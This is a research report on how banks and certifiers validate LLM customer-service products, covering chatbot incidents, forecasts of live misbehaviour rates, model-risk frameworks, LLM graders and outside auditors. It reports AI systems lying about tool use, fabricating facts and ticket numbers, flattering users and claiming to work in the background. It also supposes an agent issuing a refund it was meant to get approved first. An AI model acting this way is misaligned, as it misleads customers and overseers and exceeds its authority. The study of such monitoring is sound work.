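*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is closer to the example of the bank's assistant and the dispute deadline. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could pay full price and claim the reduction within 90 days, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* The airline's policy required him to ask before the flight. Air Canada refused the refund and, according to American Banker's *AI use in customer service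 faces legal challenges that could hit banks*, argued that it could not be held liable for the chatbot's information. A tribunal in British Columbia ruled against the airline in 2024.

It isn't clear that this chatbot used an LLM either, but LLMs make the same kind of error. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, so one test question based on that page could have caught the mistake. Moffatt discovered it only because he applied for a refund and the airline turned him down. If a traveller had believed the chatbot but never applied, there would have been no refused claim to reveal the error.

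Checking outputs against company records is a less expensive way to catch some fabrications. CX Foundation (2026), a customer-service trade site, reports that Facebook's AI support agent gave a customer a fake ticket number in April 2026. A curated test dataset could easily miss this error, because a made-up number looks real to anyone grading the text. The company's database contains every genuine ticket, so software could check each number before the customer sees it.

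The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, has received complaints about bank chatbots that raise doubts about whether banks can still meet their legal obligations. DECTA, a payments company, surveyed 1,506 consumers and analysed 159,600 app reviews for FF News' *AI Chatbots in Banking Apps Resolve Blocked Payments Just 11%* (2026). It found that chatbots resolved 11.4% of payment problems and that half of users had to turn to a person. These figures are weak evidence about accuracy, because people who review a banking app are often annoyed with it, and a chatbot can correctly tell a customer that only a member of staff can release a payment.

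### What incident reports leave out

The table compares the main failures on the same points. "Live" is the time from the start of the problem to the first fix.

| Failure | Live | What exposed it | Who was affected | Could a test set have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | 3 days | Early use and feedback | ChatGPT users | Yes, with questions on sycophancy |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 30 days | User reports | About 30% of Claude Code users, at least once | Yes, if run often on the live servers |
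| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | 34 days | User reports | Programmers | Tests showed the loss, and Anthropic accepted it |
| Claude Code's forgotten reasoning | 15 days | User reports | Programmers who resumed old sessions | Only with an hour's pause |
| Claude Code's length limits | 4 days | Broader tests | Programmers | Yes, and one did after release |
| ChatGPT's goblins | About 4 months | Complaints, then word counts | Nobody seriously | Only if someone thought to count |
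| Virgin Money's rebuke | Unknown | A public post | At least one customer | Yes |
| Commonwealth Bank's job cuts | Some weeks | Staff and their union | 45 employees | No |
| Air Canada's refund rule | Unknown | A refused claim | At least one customer | Yes |

Users or staff exposed nearly all of these failures, but this supports outcomes monitoring less strongly than it appears to, because a fault that a test stops before launch never becomes an incident. Suppose two vendors each introduce 100 faults in a year. One vendor's tests stop 95 of them and the other's stop 50, and users notice 40% of the rest. The public would hear of two faults from the first vendor and 20 from the second, all found by users, and would not learn that the first vendor's tests had stopped 95. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would need to know how many faults each vendor's tests had stopped, and no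 vendor appears to publish that number.

The 33 faults that no user noticed in this example, three from the first vendor and 30 from the second, would also be missing. Programmers are unusually good at noticing failures because bad code often stops working in front of them, and they have public forums and the skill to document a problem. A bank customer who pays the wrong fee has none of these advantages, so user reports would probably work less well for the bank's assistant than they did for Claude Code.

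Companies also decide which failures to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of these accounts after public criticism, and each had an interest in describing a fault it had understood and repaired. Their timelines are probably accurate, since many users keep records that could expose a false one. But the accounts can't show how often a company finds a decline and doesn't disclose it, or never finds it.

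### Failure rates in real traffic

A study can avoid this selection by choosing the failures in advance and counting them in a random sample of real use, whether or not anyone complains. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI. They replayed old conversations with GPT-5.4 to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the same 20 after release. The table gives the rates for six of them, per 100,000 responses.

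| Behaviour | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the live rate. The replay correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which would be useful to know before a launch. Fabricated facts are closer to a bank's main worry, and the replay predicted that their rate would halve, but it rose by a fifth.

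Overall, the replay did no better than a simple forecast that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, largely because of its forecasts for fabricated facts and the calculator. It did better when behaviour changed substantially, with the closer forecast for eight of the 11 rates that moved by at least half. A company can't make the simple forecast unless it has already measured its failures in live use, so this result is a point in favour of outcomes monitoring.

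Difficult test prompts were a less reliable guide to live failure rates. OpenAI builds these prompts around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns in its GPT-5.4 safety report that their error rates don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult prompts on harassment, but only about 0.06% of its live responses failed in that category. Underestimates are more worrying for a certifier. On non-violent wrongdoing, the model passed every difficult prompt. Williams and colleagues used that score to forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 live responses, based on how earlier models' scores related to their live rates. The true rate was 11.4 per 100,000, about 16 times the forecast.

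The forecasting record deserves some trust because the team published its own corrections. It registered forecasts before the launch in March 2026, then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts in April, before looking at the live results. Later it found that someone had entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made the simple forecast look worse than it was, and correcting it removed the replay's apparent lead. Both the forecasts and the live counts would still omit any failure that the automated graders can't detect.

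These results may not carry over to a bank. The study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, as the bank in the example would. A bank's accuracy would also depend on how faithfully its replay software copied the live service. In OpenAI's study, a perfect copy would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21, for the calculator, to about 2.5.

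Outside testers must replay public conversations, which works only for some products. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Nearly all of their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the rate in live use. Outside testers usually have to grade without seeing the models' private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agentic AI than for the rest. The public conversations were mostly short chats, and 3% were only a greeting.

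A certifier could therefore learn something from public data about an assistant that only talks, but much less about one that can refund a fee. OpenAI made its replays of coding agents realistic by giving the simulator the original records and the code as it stood at the time. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked the records and code. For the bank's assistant, the equivalent would be the customer conversations and the fee schedule and policy pages in force when they took place, and only the bank has those.

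## How banks and testing firms validate LLM products

Banks hold the conversations and documents that outside testers lack, but few of them validate every LLM product they use. Risk.net, a trade publication, canvassed 13 banks for *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), which appeared four days before supervisors replaced SR 11-7. Only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated LLMs by default, according to a summary on the outlet's *Risk Management* page. The other 11, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to validate them based on the level of risk.

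### The argument over Copilot

Microsoft Copilot is an LLM assistant that office workers use to draft emails and summarise documents. Most banks gave it to staff without validating it, on the ground that it was a productivity tool and not a model, as the Risk.net comment article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* recounts. An unnamed head of AI at a large global bank defended this choice: "You cannot validate a foundation model." (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies build products.)

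Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, told Risk.net that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. But in a paper published in March 2026, Sharma argued that banks should still classify generative systems, and the applications built on them, as models and validate them before deployment, because doing so reveals their weaknesses. Sharma accepts that this validation can't be exhaustive and would add human review and a library of approved prompts. Sharma based the recommendation on tests but withheld the results as confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the validation achieved.

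The two positions differ less than they seem to. Validation checks a model against its intended use, and Copilot has no single intended use, so nobody could test everything that staff might ask of it. A bank can still test one use, such as summarising complaint calls, and restrict the uses it hasn't tested. Calling Copilot a "productivity tool" is a weak reason to skip even that, because if a loan officer asks it to summarise an applicant's accounts and it leaves out a debt, the mistake still enters a credit decision.

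The comment article also notes that supervisors wrote SR 11-7 by codifying what banks were already doing. They may do the same for generative AI, and banks that had dropped validation would then have to catch up.

### A framework from Wells Fargo staff

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes what validating an LLM product involves under SR 11-7's headings. Its seven authors work at Wells Fargo, but the views are theirs, not the bank's. Validation starts with a risk rating based on how heavily the business relies on the output, how serious an error would be, how complex the model is and whether the necessary controls are feasible. The rating sets the minimum amount of checking. Developers then test the product, and validators challenge those results and run their own tests.

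For conceptual soundness, validators carry out six reviews:

- **Literature.** They read the published evidence on the chosen LLM's strengths and weaknesses for this use.
- **Data.** They check that the test sample represents real use, that its human grades are consistent and that no personal information has leaked into it.
- **Specification.** They ask developers to justify the prompt and settings such as temperature, and check how much text the model can take in at once.
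- **Explainability.** They try to trace each fact in an answer to a source document. Bhattacharyya and colleagues admit that explaining a model's behaviour as a whole still needs considerable research.
- **Fairness.** They compare results between groups of people, or use public tests for bias.
- **Benchmarking.** They compare the product with alternatives, including simpler ones.

The last of these reviews can compare the product with a simpler alternative, which a certifier with a test dataset would never do. For the bank's customer-service assistant, the alternative might be a search box that shows the customer the relevant line of the fee schedule. If customers find the right fee just as often with the search box, the bank has little reason to accept the risks of generated text.

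Outcomes analysis has five reviews. The right-hand column below considers whether each would expose the bank's outdated page on overdraft fees.

| Review | What validators do | Would it expose the old page? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Score whether the retrieved documents support the answer, and whether both fit the question | Not by itself, because the old page supports the wrong fee |
| Robustness | Reword the question, misspell it or reorder the retrieved passages | Perhaps, if reordering makes the answer switch between fees |
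| Weak spots | Group questions by topic and score each group | Yes, if the graders know the current fee |
| Hallucination | Look for statements that the sources contradict or that change between attempts | Only if the answers are inconsistent |
| Toxicity | Run software that detects offensive language | No |

The performance review relies on a measure called faithfulness, the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved documents support, so an assistant that accurately repeats an outdated page gets a perfect score. One of the hallucination checks has the LLM answer the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning sign, so a mistake the model makes every time will pass. Another has the LLM write questions about the facts in its own answer, answer them separately and compare the results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognise that automated checks make errors and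 want people to grade a sample to measure how large they are.

In this framework, an outcome is a judgement about the text, not a later event such as a default. None of the five reviews involves checking whether a customer went on to pay the wrong fee, and validators could complete all five before launch. The reviews are useful tests, but they don't serve the purpose supervisors intended for back-tests.

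Before approving the launch, validators confirm that the live system gives the same output as the development version when the prompt and settings are the same. They also check the controls, such as locking the product to its approved task. After launch, a monitoring plan states how often the bank will measure performance, which results are acceptable and what it will do if performance falls short. Suggested measures include user feedback, the share of attempts that produce an answer, and the stability of the topics users ask about. A change in topics could alert the bank to the new payment scam. The framework leaves the thresholds to the bank and doesn't report any failure that these checks have caught.

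### Testing the parts and the whole

An LLM product can fail even when its LLM works well, because many faults arise where one component hands over to another. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) at Prometeia, an Italian consulting and software company, use this argument against approving LLM products in finance on test scores alone. They divide validation into five pillars: data, model design, performance, use and governance, and IT implementation. The IT pillar covers issues that a test dataset leaves out, such as whether the product can handle a surge of customers and what happens when the vendor's service goes down.

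Validators' most useful technique is the replay test, in which they rerun a task while changing one component. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment. A validator asks the question again but supplies the correct policy page by hand. If the answer is now right, the fault is probably in the search. If it is still wrong, the validator looks at the prompt or the LLM. Validators need to know which component failed because rewriting the prompt won't help if the search keeps finding the wrong page.

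Products that take actions need closer inspection. An agent might correctly tell a customer that it has refunded a fee, although it was supposed to get approval first. A test of whether its final message is accurate would miss this failure. Payzun and colleagues therefore want validators to read the full record of what the agent did, including the tools it used, the permissions it relied on and the cases it should have passed to a person.

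Payzun and colleagues propose rerunning three kinds of case whenever the LLM, prompt or search index changes: those the product previously handled correctly, known failures and high-risk scenarios. Each fault that a customer discovers can become a test question for the next version, so monitoring also supplies cases for later testing. The process ends in approval, conditional approval or rejection instead of a single score. Payzun and colleagues say that their experience supports testing the whole system, but they publish no data from it. The paper is therefore persuasive about where faults can arise, but it gives no evidence of how often they do.

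### Treating an answer as one draw of many

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose asking a model the same question many times and studying the whole spread of answers. They work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa. In one experiment, they described a borrower who earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year towards debts and had missed no payments. Their rules defined medium risk as debt payments of 30% to 50% of income, so this borrower, at 40%, was medium risk. They asked one of Google's lighter models for the borrower's risk level in five wordings, 100 times per wording at each of three temperatures.

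The model sometimes answered "high risk", and how often depended strongly on the prompt's wording. Asking it to review the ratio before answering did not reliably help, and some versions of that request made the results worse. When one prompt asked for a classification followed by an explanation, the model sometimes began with "high risk" and then corrected itself. Its final classification for that prompt was right every time, but software that reads only the first line would have recorded some wrong answers.

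To compare two sets of answers, Garcia-Lorite and Merino use measures such as the total variation distance:

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of answer $i$ in the two sets. Suppose in January the assistant gives the right overdraft fee in 96 of 100 attempts, the old fee in 3 and no fee in 1. In June the figures are 88, 4 and 8. The distance is half of 8 + 1 + 7 percentage points, or 0.08. That is probably more than chance would produce, but the distance doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. A validator has to read the answers to see that most of the change comes from the assistant giving no fee more often.

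The same approach can measure how well a control works. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked the model for the best album ever, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% of 50 attempts at the highest temperature. After they told it they disliked that album, it still named it in 4%, a reduction of about 95%. A bank could test its instruction not to give investment advice in the same way, by asking the assistant a question that invites such advice, with and without the instruction.

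A hundred attempts are too few to reveal rare failures, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino accept that some problems will appear only in use. They would feed production logs back into later tests.

### Seventeen applications in Singapore

The most substantial account of how testers work comes from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. In February 2025 it launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an email generator for Standard Chartered's wealth managers, an internal chatbot at the bank UOB and a summariser of medical reports at Changi General Hospital. Each application had to be live or planned for launch, and an outside firm had to test it as a whole.

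Participants found it hard to decide what to test. Some started with a long list of AI risks and rated each one for their application, as PwC did with Standard Chartered. Others, including Changi Airport, first asked what would matter most to the organisation and the people affected. Using a list makes it easier to justify the choice of tests to a regulator, but the second approach is often faster. Participants were most concerned about accuracy and robustness, compliance with existing rules, and harmful content.

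After choosing a risk, testers needed a way to measure it. For the airport's chatbot, one measure was the share of refused requests that it should have answered. General-purpose measures could mislead. A summary of a colonoscopy report could score well by including nearly every important fact, yet be useless because it gave the wrong number of polyps. Measures of "faithfulness" also differed, with some checking that the source supports a statement and others only that the source doesn't contradict it.

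Testers used off-the-shelf benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications. Benchmarks suited risks that are much the same everywhere, such as offensive content or insecure code. They couldn't show whether a chatbot answered correctly from an organisation's own documents, because no public dataset contains those answers. Testers built application-specific datasets in nine cases, simulated unusual situations in ten and attacked the application in seven. This supports Pasfield's case for a separate exam for each use, but also suggests that one exam for all banking assistants might be too general, since each bank has its own fees and policies.

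Thirteen of the 17 had major difficulty finding or creating realistic test data. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many pairs of organisations spent 50 to 100 hours in total. A test of 300 cases without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1%. In a guest article for the pilot's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI says that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases. That level of confidence actually requires about 92,000 prompts, and 10,000 give only a 63% chance of catching the failure.

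At the hospital, the testing firm SoftServe relied less on opinion by comparing the facts that the LLM had extracted from each patient's reports with a doctor's version. Ordinary code then applied the medical guideline to those facts and checked the recommendation. A bank could similarly extract the fee from each of the assistant's answers and compare it with the current schedule, without anyone grading the prose.

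The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how testers work but not how many faults they found. Testers could not use live production data during the pilot.

### Corrections, complaints and sampled reviews

The AI Verify Foundation recommends watching for cases where users or reviewers ignore or overrule the output, as a proxy outcome. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's examiner framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from one "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Only a human in the loop makes a decision on every output. Twelve of the 17 Singapore applications had a human in the loop.

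Sharma calls human review the most important single control against hallucination. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden (2025), who heads an analytics company and a professional association of model risk managers, considers reliance on it a fallacy. Breeden cites research showing that people watching for rare events become less attentive over time, and that airport screeners miss more dangerous items when such items are rare. People also come to trust a system that is usually right.

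Staff review can still be useful, but this research makes the correction rate harder to interpret. If staff change 6% of the assistant's drafts in January and 2% in June, the drafts may have improved, or staff may have stopped reading them closely. The bank could find out which by occasionally inserting drafts with known mistakes and counting how many of the mistakes staff catch.

Complaints are more useful when the bank records what went wrong. Payzun and colleagues want feedback systems to capture incorrect answers, missing evidence and failures to pass a case to staff, as well as customer satisfaction. A thumbs down could mean any of these failures, or only that the customer dislikes a fee. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention that banks can use LLMs to summarise complaint calls, so a bank might also search those summaries for complaints that the assistant misled a customer.

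Expert review of sampled conversations comes closest to ground truth but costs the most. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest grouping text by meaning and sampling from every group, so that a small sample still covers uncommon subjects. Breeden would have an LLM screen the sampled messages first. Staff write a list of statements that should be true of any acceptable message, such as "the message does not recommend an investment". The LLM checks each message against the list and sends doubtful ones to a person. Specific statements should be easier to check than a vague question about whether a message is ethical. Staff would still need to read a random sample of the messages the LLM clears.

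Breeden ranks this kind of monitoring above validation before launch, partly on the grounds that LLMs keep learning from new data. This is misleading, because the models in most products stay fixed between updates. Better reasons for the same ranking are that vendors update the models and users ask unexpected questions. Breeden also wants banks to decide in advance which results would make them switch the product off, and to keep a replacement ready. Otherwise, a bank that has dismissed its call-centre staff may keep using an assistant it knows is faulty.

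### How far automated graders agree with experts

Testers in the Singapore pilot used LLMs to grade answers in 13 or 14 of the 17 applications, usually after calibrating the LLMs against human judgment. How often such a grader agrees with experts is a poor measure of its quality when errors are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A grader that approves every answer agrees with the experts 97% of the time but catches none of the errors. A better grader that catches 24 of the 30 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good answers agrees with them only about 95% of the time.

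Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side marks an answer wrong. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader that approves everything scores 0, and the better one scores about 0.44. About two-thirds of the better grader's flags are still false alarms. That is tolerable if a person reads the flags, but not if the bank reports the raw count as its error rate.

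*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which LLM graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, the grader agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%, so a vendor could truthfully quote the higher figure.

Agreement between LLM graders and humans also varies by criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLMs graded replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas against a human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. A bank should therefore check its grader separately on fees, deadlines and advice. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to cyberattacks, reports a kappa of 0.94 against a single security expert, using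 a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The grading followed specific checkpoints, which probably made agreement easier.

In finance, *ICBCBench* (2026) reports that LLM graders and experts agreed in 72.9% of comparisons between research reports, more often than the experts agreed with one another. *Fund2Persona* (2026) reports 78.7% accuracy in choosing the better of two pieces of investment advice, where guessing would give 50%. These are respectable results on subjective tasks, but a bank mostly needs to know whether an answer is wrong, and choosing the better of two answers doesn't establish that, because both could be wrong.

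Graders have biases too. Payzun and colleagues list 19 pitfalls, including a preference for the answer shown first, longer answers and confident citations, even invented ones. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five LLMs grading assessments of merchants' risk gave scores 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payment-industry experts did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 overrated their own work by more than a point, while GPT-5.1 showed almost no such bias. PwC, which sells LLM-based testing, says in the pilot's report that it has not observed this favouritism in its assessments. The bias evidently depends on the model, so a bank has to measure it for the grader it uses.

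Using several graders helps only if someone examines their disagreements. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), the rankings by GPT-5.5 and a Gemini model were almost uncorrelated (0.03), though all four graders put the same model last. But *FORCE-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.944 between two graders on the accuracy of research into companies' financial obligations. Graders may agree more when checking facts than when judging overall quality. If so, a bank can rely on them more to grade answers about overdraft fees than answers about whether a charge is worth disputing.

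The grader can also change. If its vendor updates the model, the assistant's measured error rate may jump even though the assistant has not changed. Payzun and colleagues advise keeping the grader on a fixed version. The bank could also keep a few hundred conversations graded by experts and rerun the grader on them after each update.

### Sanctions screening and the missing results

Banks must check customers and payments against sanctions lists, and the software they use flags many innocent people with similar names. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, presents a case study of an LLM-based model that reduces these false alerts. The paper extends SR 11-7 with measures of how much the model's answers vary with the prompt, how stable they are and how closely they match human judgement. Its abstract and key points claim better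 precision and easier auditing but give no numbers.

Precision is the share of alerts that are genuine, and it can improve while the bank becomes less safe. Suppose the old system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are genuine, and the LLM cuts them to 100, of which 9 are genuine. Precision rises from 1% to 9% and staff save time, but the bank misses one sanctioned party. To judge the model, a reader would need the number of genuine matches it dismissed, which the bank could estimate by sampling the dismissed alerts.

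Results of that kind are scarce in this literature, which mostly proposes methods. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Payzun and colleagues, and Breeden describe checks but don't report what those checks caught. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes sorting risks into six categories and matching tests to each, with a help assistant for clinical research software as its example. Garcia-Lorite and Merino did measure errors, but in an experiment rather than in a product customers were using.

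None of these works appears to count the failures that live monitoring caught after a test set had missed them. Confidentiality explains part of this, and banks have little reason to publicize their mistakes. A bank could count these failures from its own records by noting, for each confirmed failure, which check found it first and whether the test set contained a question that should have exposed it.

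## Whether bank-style validation can serve a certifier

A bank can keep that count because it holds the records, chose the product and can switch it off. A certifier starts with none of these advantages, because it judges a product that another company built and runs, often for the customers of many different firms. Regulators and AI developers have tried to solve parts of this problem for medical devices, high-risk AI and the most advanced models. Their schemes give some idea of which parts of SR 11-7 a certifier could use.

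### Who loses when the product fails

A bank loses its own money when its credit model fails, so it has a reason to listen to its validators, whereas a certifier loses nothing directly when a product it approved misleads a customer. If companies choose and pay their own certifier, a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could choose among agencies.

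But the bank has less incentive to validate its assistant well than to validate its loan models well. A customer who trusts the assistant about a dispute deadline that turns out to be wrong loses the disputed money, while the bank may lose only some goodwill. An outside certifier could therefore have better incentives than the bank's own validators, if its income doesn't depend on approving products.

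A new California law addresses the crudest form of this conflict. It lets independent verification organisations, which are auditors the state designates as experts in AI risk, charge market rates to the companies they assess. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) bars them from accepting terms that tie payment to the result. A company therefore can't pay its auditor a bonus for passing a product, but the auditor may still fear losing next year's contract if it fails one.

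Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a more thorough remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment, published in 2013, changed several things at once, so it's hard to know which mattered most. The rechecking would also be harder to do for an LLM's explanation of fees than for a smokestack reading.

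AI companies have not settled on anything similar. Anthropic's policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no settled funding system exists. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also has a commercial interest in businesses trusting AI, because it helps them adopt it.

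Legal protection could weaken the incentive to keep monitoring. Axios' *Bill spotlight* describes an earlier plan to give companies some immunity in exchange for certification. The final California law offers less protection, because a court may consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. So a bank with a certified assistant would still have a reason to look for errors after the test.

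### Access to what happened

Pasfield's certifier, unlike a bank's validators, never sees results from live use. A company might refuse to share them with an outsider, especially one that intends to publish.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is the closest existing parallel to bank supervision. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have office space, company equipment and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance,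 and it decides what falls into them.

METR's work inside Anthropic has already produced one report, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

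METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The evaluators had secured the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

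The report shows that an outsider can get deep access without a law requiring it, but not that such access catches product failures, because METR was studying something else. Readers also can't verify much of its reasoning.

Secrecy should be less of an obstacle for the bank's assistant. A certifier could publish that it found 24 wrong answers in 500 conversations without revealing anything useful to a competitor. The bank might still find the number embarrassing, so a contract signed before anyone knows the result would have to guarantee publication.

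### Authority to act

A bank can withdraw a model that fails validation. A certifier can only withdraw its certificate, and the product may go on running.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The last point is hard to answer, since a national bank can't dismiss its OCC examiners. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and independence.

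Even legal authority doesn't guarantee that examiners will see a problem. The OCC had examiners stationed at JPMorgan during the London Whale losses, but the Senate subcommittee that investigated found that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to the agency. A certifier that relies on a bank's summaries would be in a similar position, so it should choose for itself which conversations to read.

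Legislators have begun to give outside AI auditors a formal role.

| Measure | Status | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria for verifiers due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary assessment; designated verifiers report to the state each year |
| California AB 1405 | Signed the same day | A registry by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may do covered audits |
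| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026 | Annual independent audits of major developers of advanced AI |
| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | Signed April 2026 | A study of independent verification |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 | A voluntary pilot |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; in committee | Ongoing assessment of the largest developers by licensed verifiers |

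None of these measures would require the bank to have its assistant certified. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes laws that concern compliance with state law in California and the largest developers in Illinois. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade group opposed the California bills, arguing that they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. Fathom (2026) welcomed Virginia's law as a first step, but the law only directs a commission to evaluate the idea.

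The FRONTIER Act would go furthest. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, describes mandatory incident reports and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Developers would also have to publish a report for each new or substantially modified model. According to BillTrack50, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws on auditing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Even if Congress passes it, a chatbot that misquotes a fee would fall far below the bill's threshold.

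Fathom says in its statement on the bill that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when the verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This amounts to back-testing the verifier, and it would suit ordinary certifiers too. Suppose a certifier approves 20 assistants with exam error rates of about 4%, and later reviews of live use find 8% on average. The exam is then a poor guide to live performance, however qualified the certifier's staff are. California's agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and poor records when it decides whether to suspend a verifier, but the law doesn't specifically mention work that fails in the field.

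Even without legislation, a certifier has some power through trademark law. It can register its badge as a certification mark, license it on conditions and sue a company that keeps displaying it after its certification is suspended. Under US law, the certifier can lose the mark if it fails to control how others use it. How much this matters to a bank depends on whether customers, insurers or business partners care about the badge, and nobody knows yet whether they would.

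### One bank's use and everyone's

Under SR 11-7, validators asked whether a model worked for their own bank's purpose. A certificate for "bank assistants" would cover a much wider range of conditions. Suppose a vendor sells the same assistant to 40 banks, and its error rate is 4% at 39 of them and 20% at the other, which forgot to remove an old policy page. The average across all 40 is 4.4%. A pooled sample of 500 conversations would then contain about 22 errors, compared with 20 if every bank's rate were 4%, and that difference is too small to notice.

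The certifier could test the vendor's software once, in depth, and then give each bank's installation a shorter exam based on that bank's fees and policies. This costs more than a single certificate, but a bank's customers would learn very little from the software exam alone.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement standards, has chosen to test models across several fields instead. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, announced in July 2026, tests models on data their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the first tests cover models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST plans to add language processing. Participation is voluntary, and a result is not a government endorsement.

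This is a good way to stop developers from training on the test, but it doesn't check live use afterwards. NIST itself warns that early results may not predict performance across real applications. The tests also cover only the models, not the documents and prompt around them.

A bank certifier could still use part of the programme. Outside experts may contribute datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them. If NIST opens the programme to text, a group of banks could submit questions about the rules they share, such as federal limits on a customer's liability for card fraud. Each bank would then need its own test only for what differs between banks.

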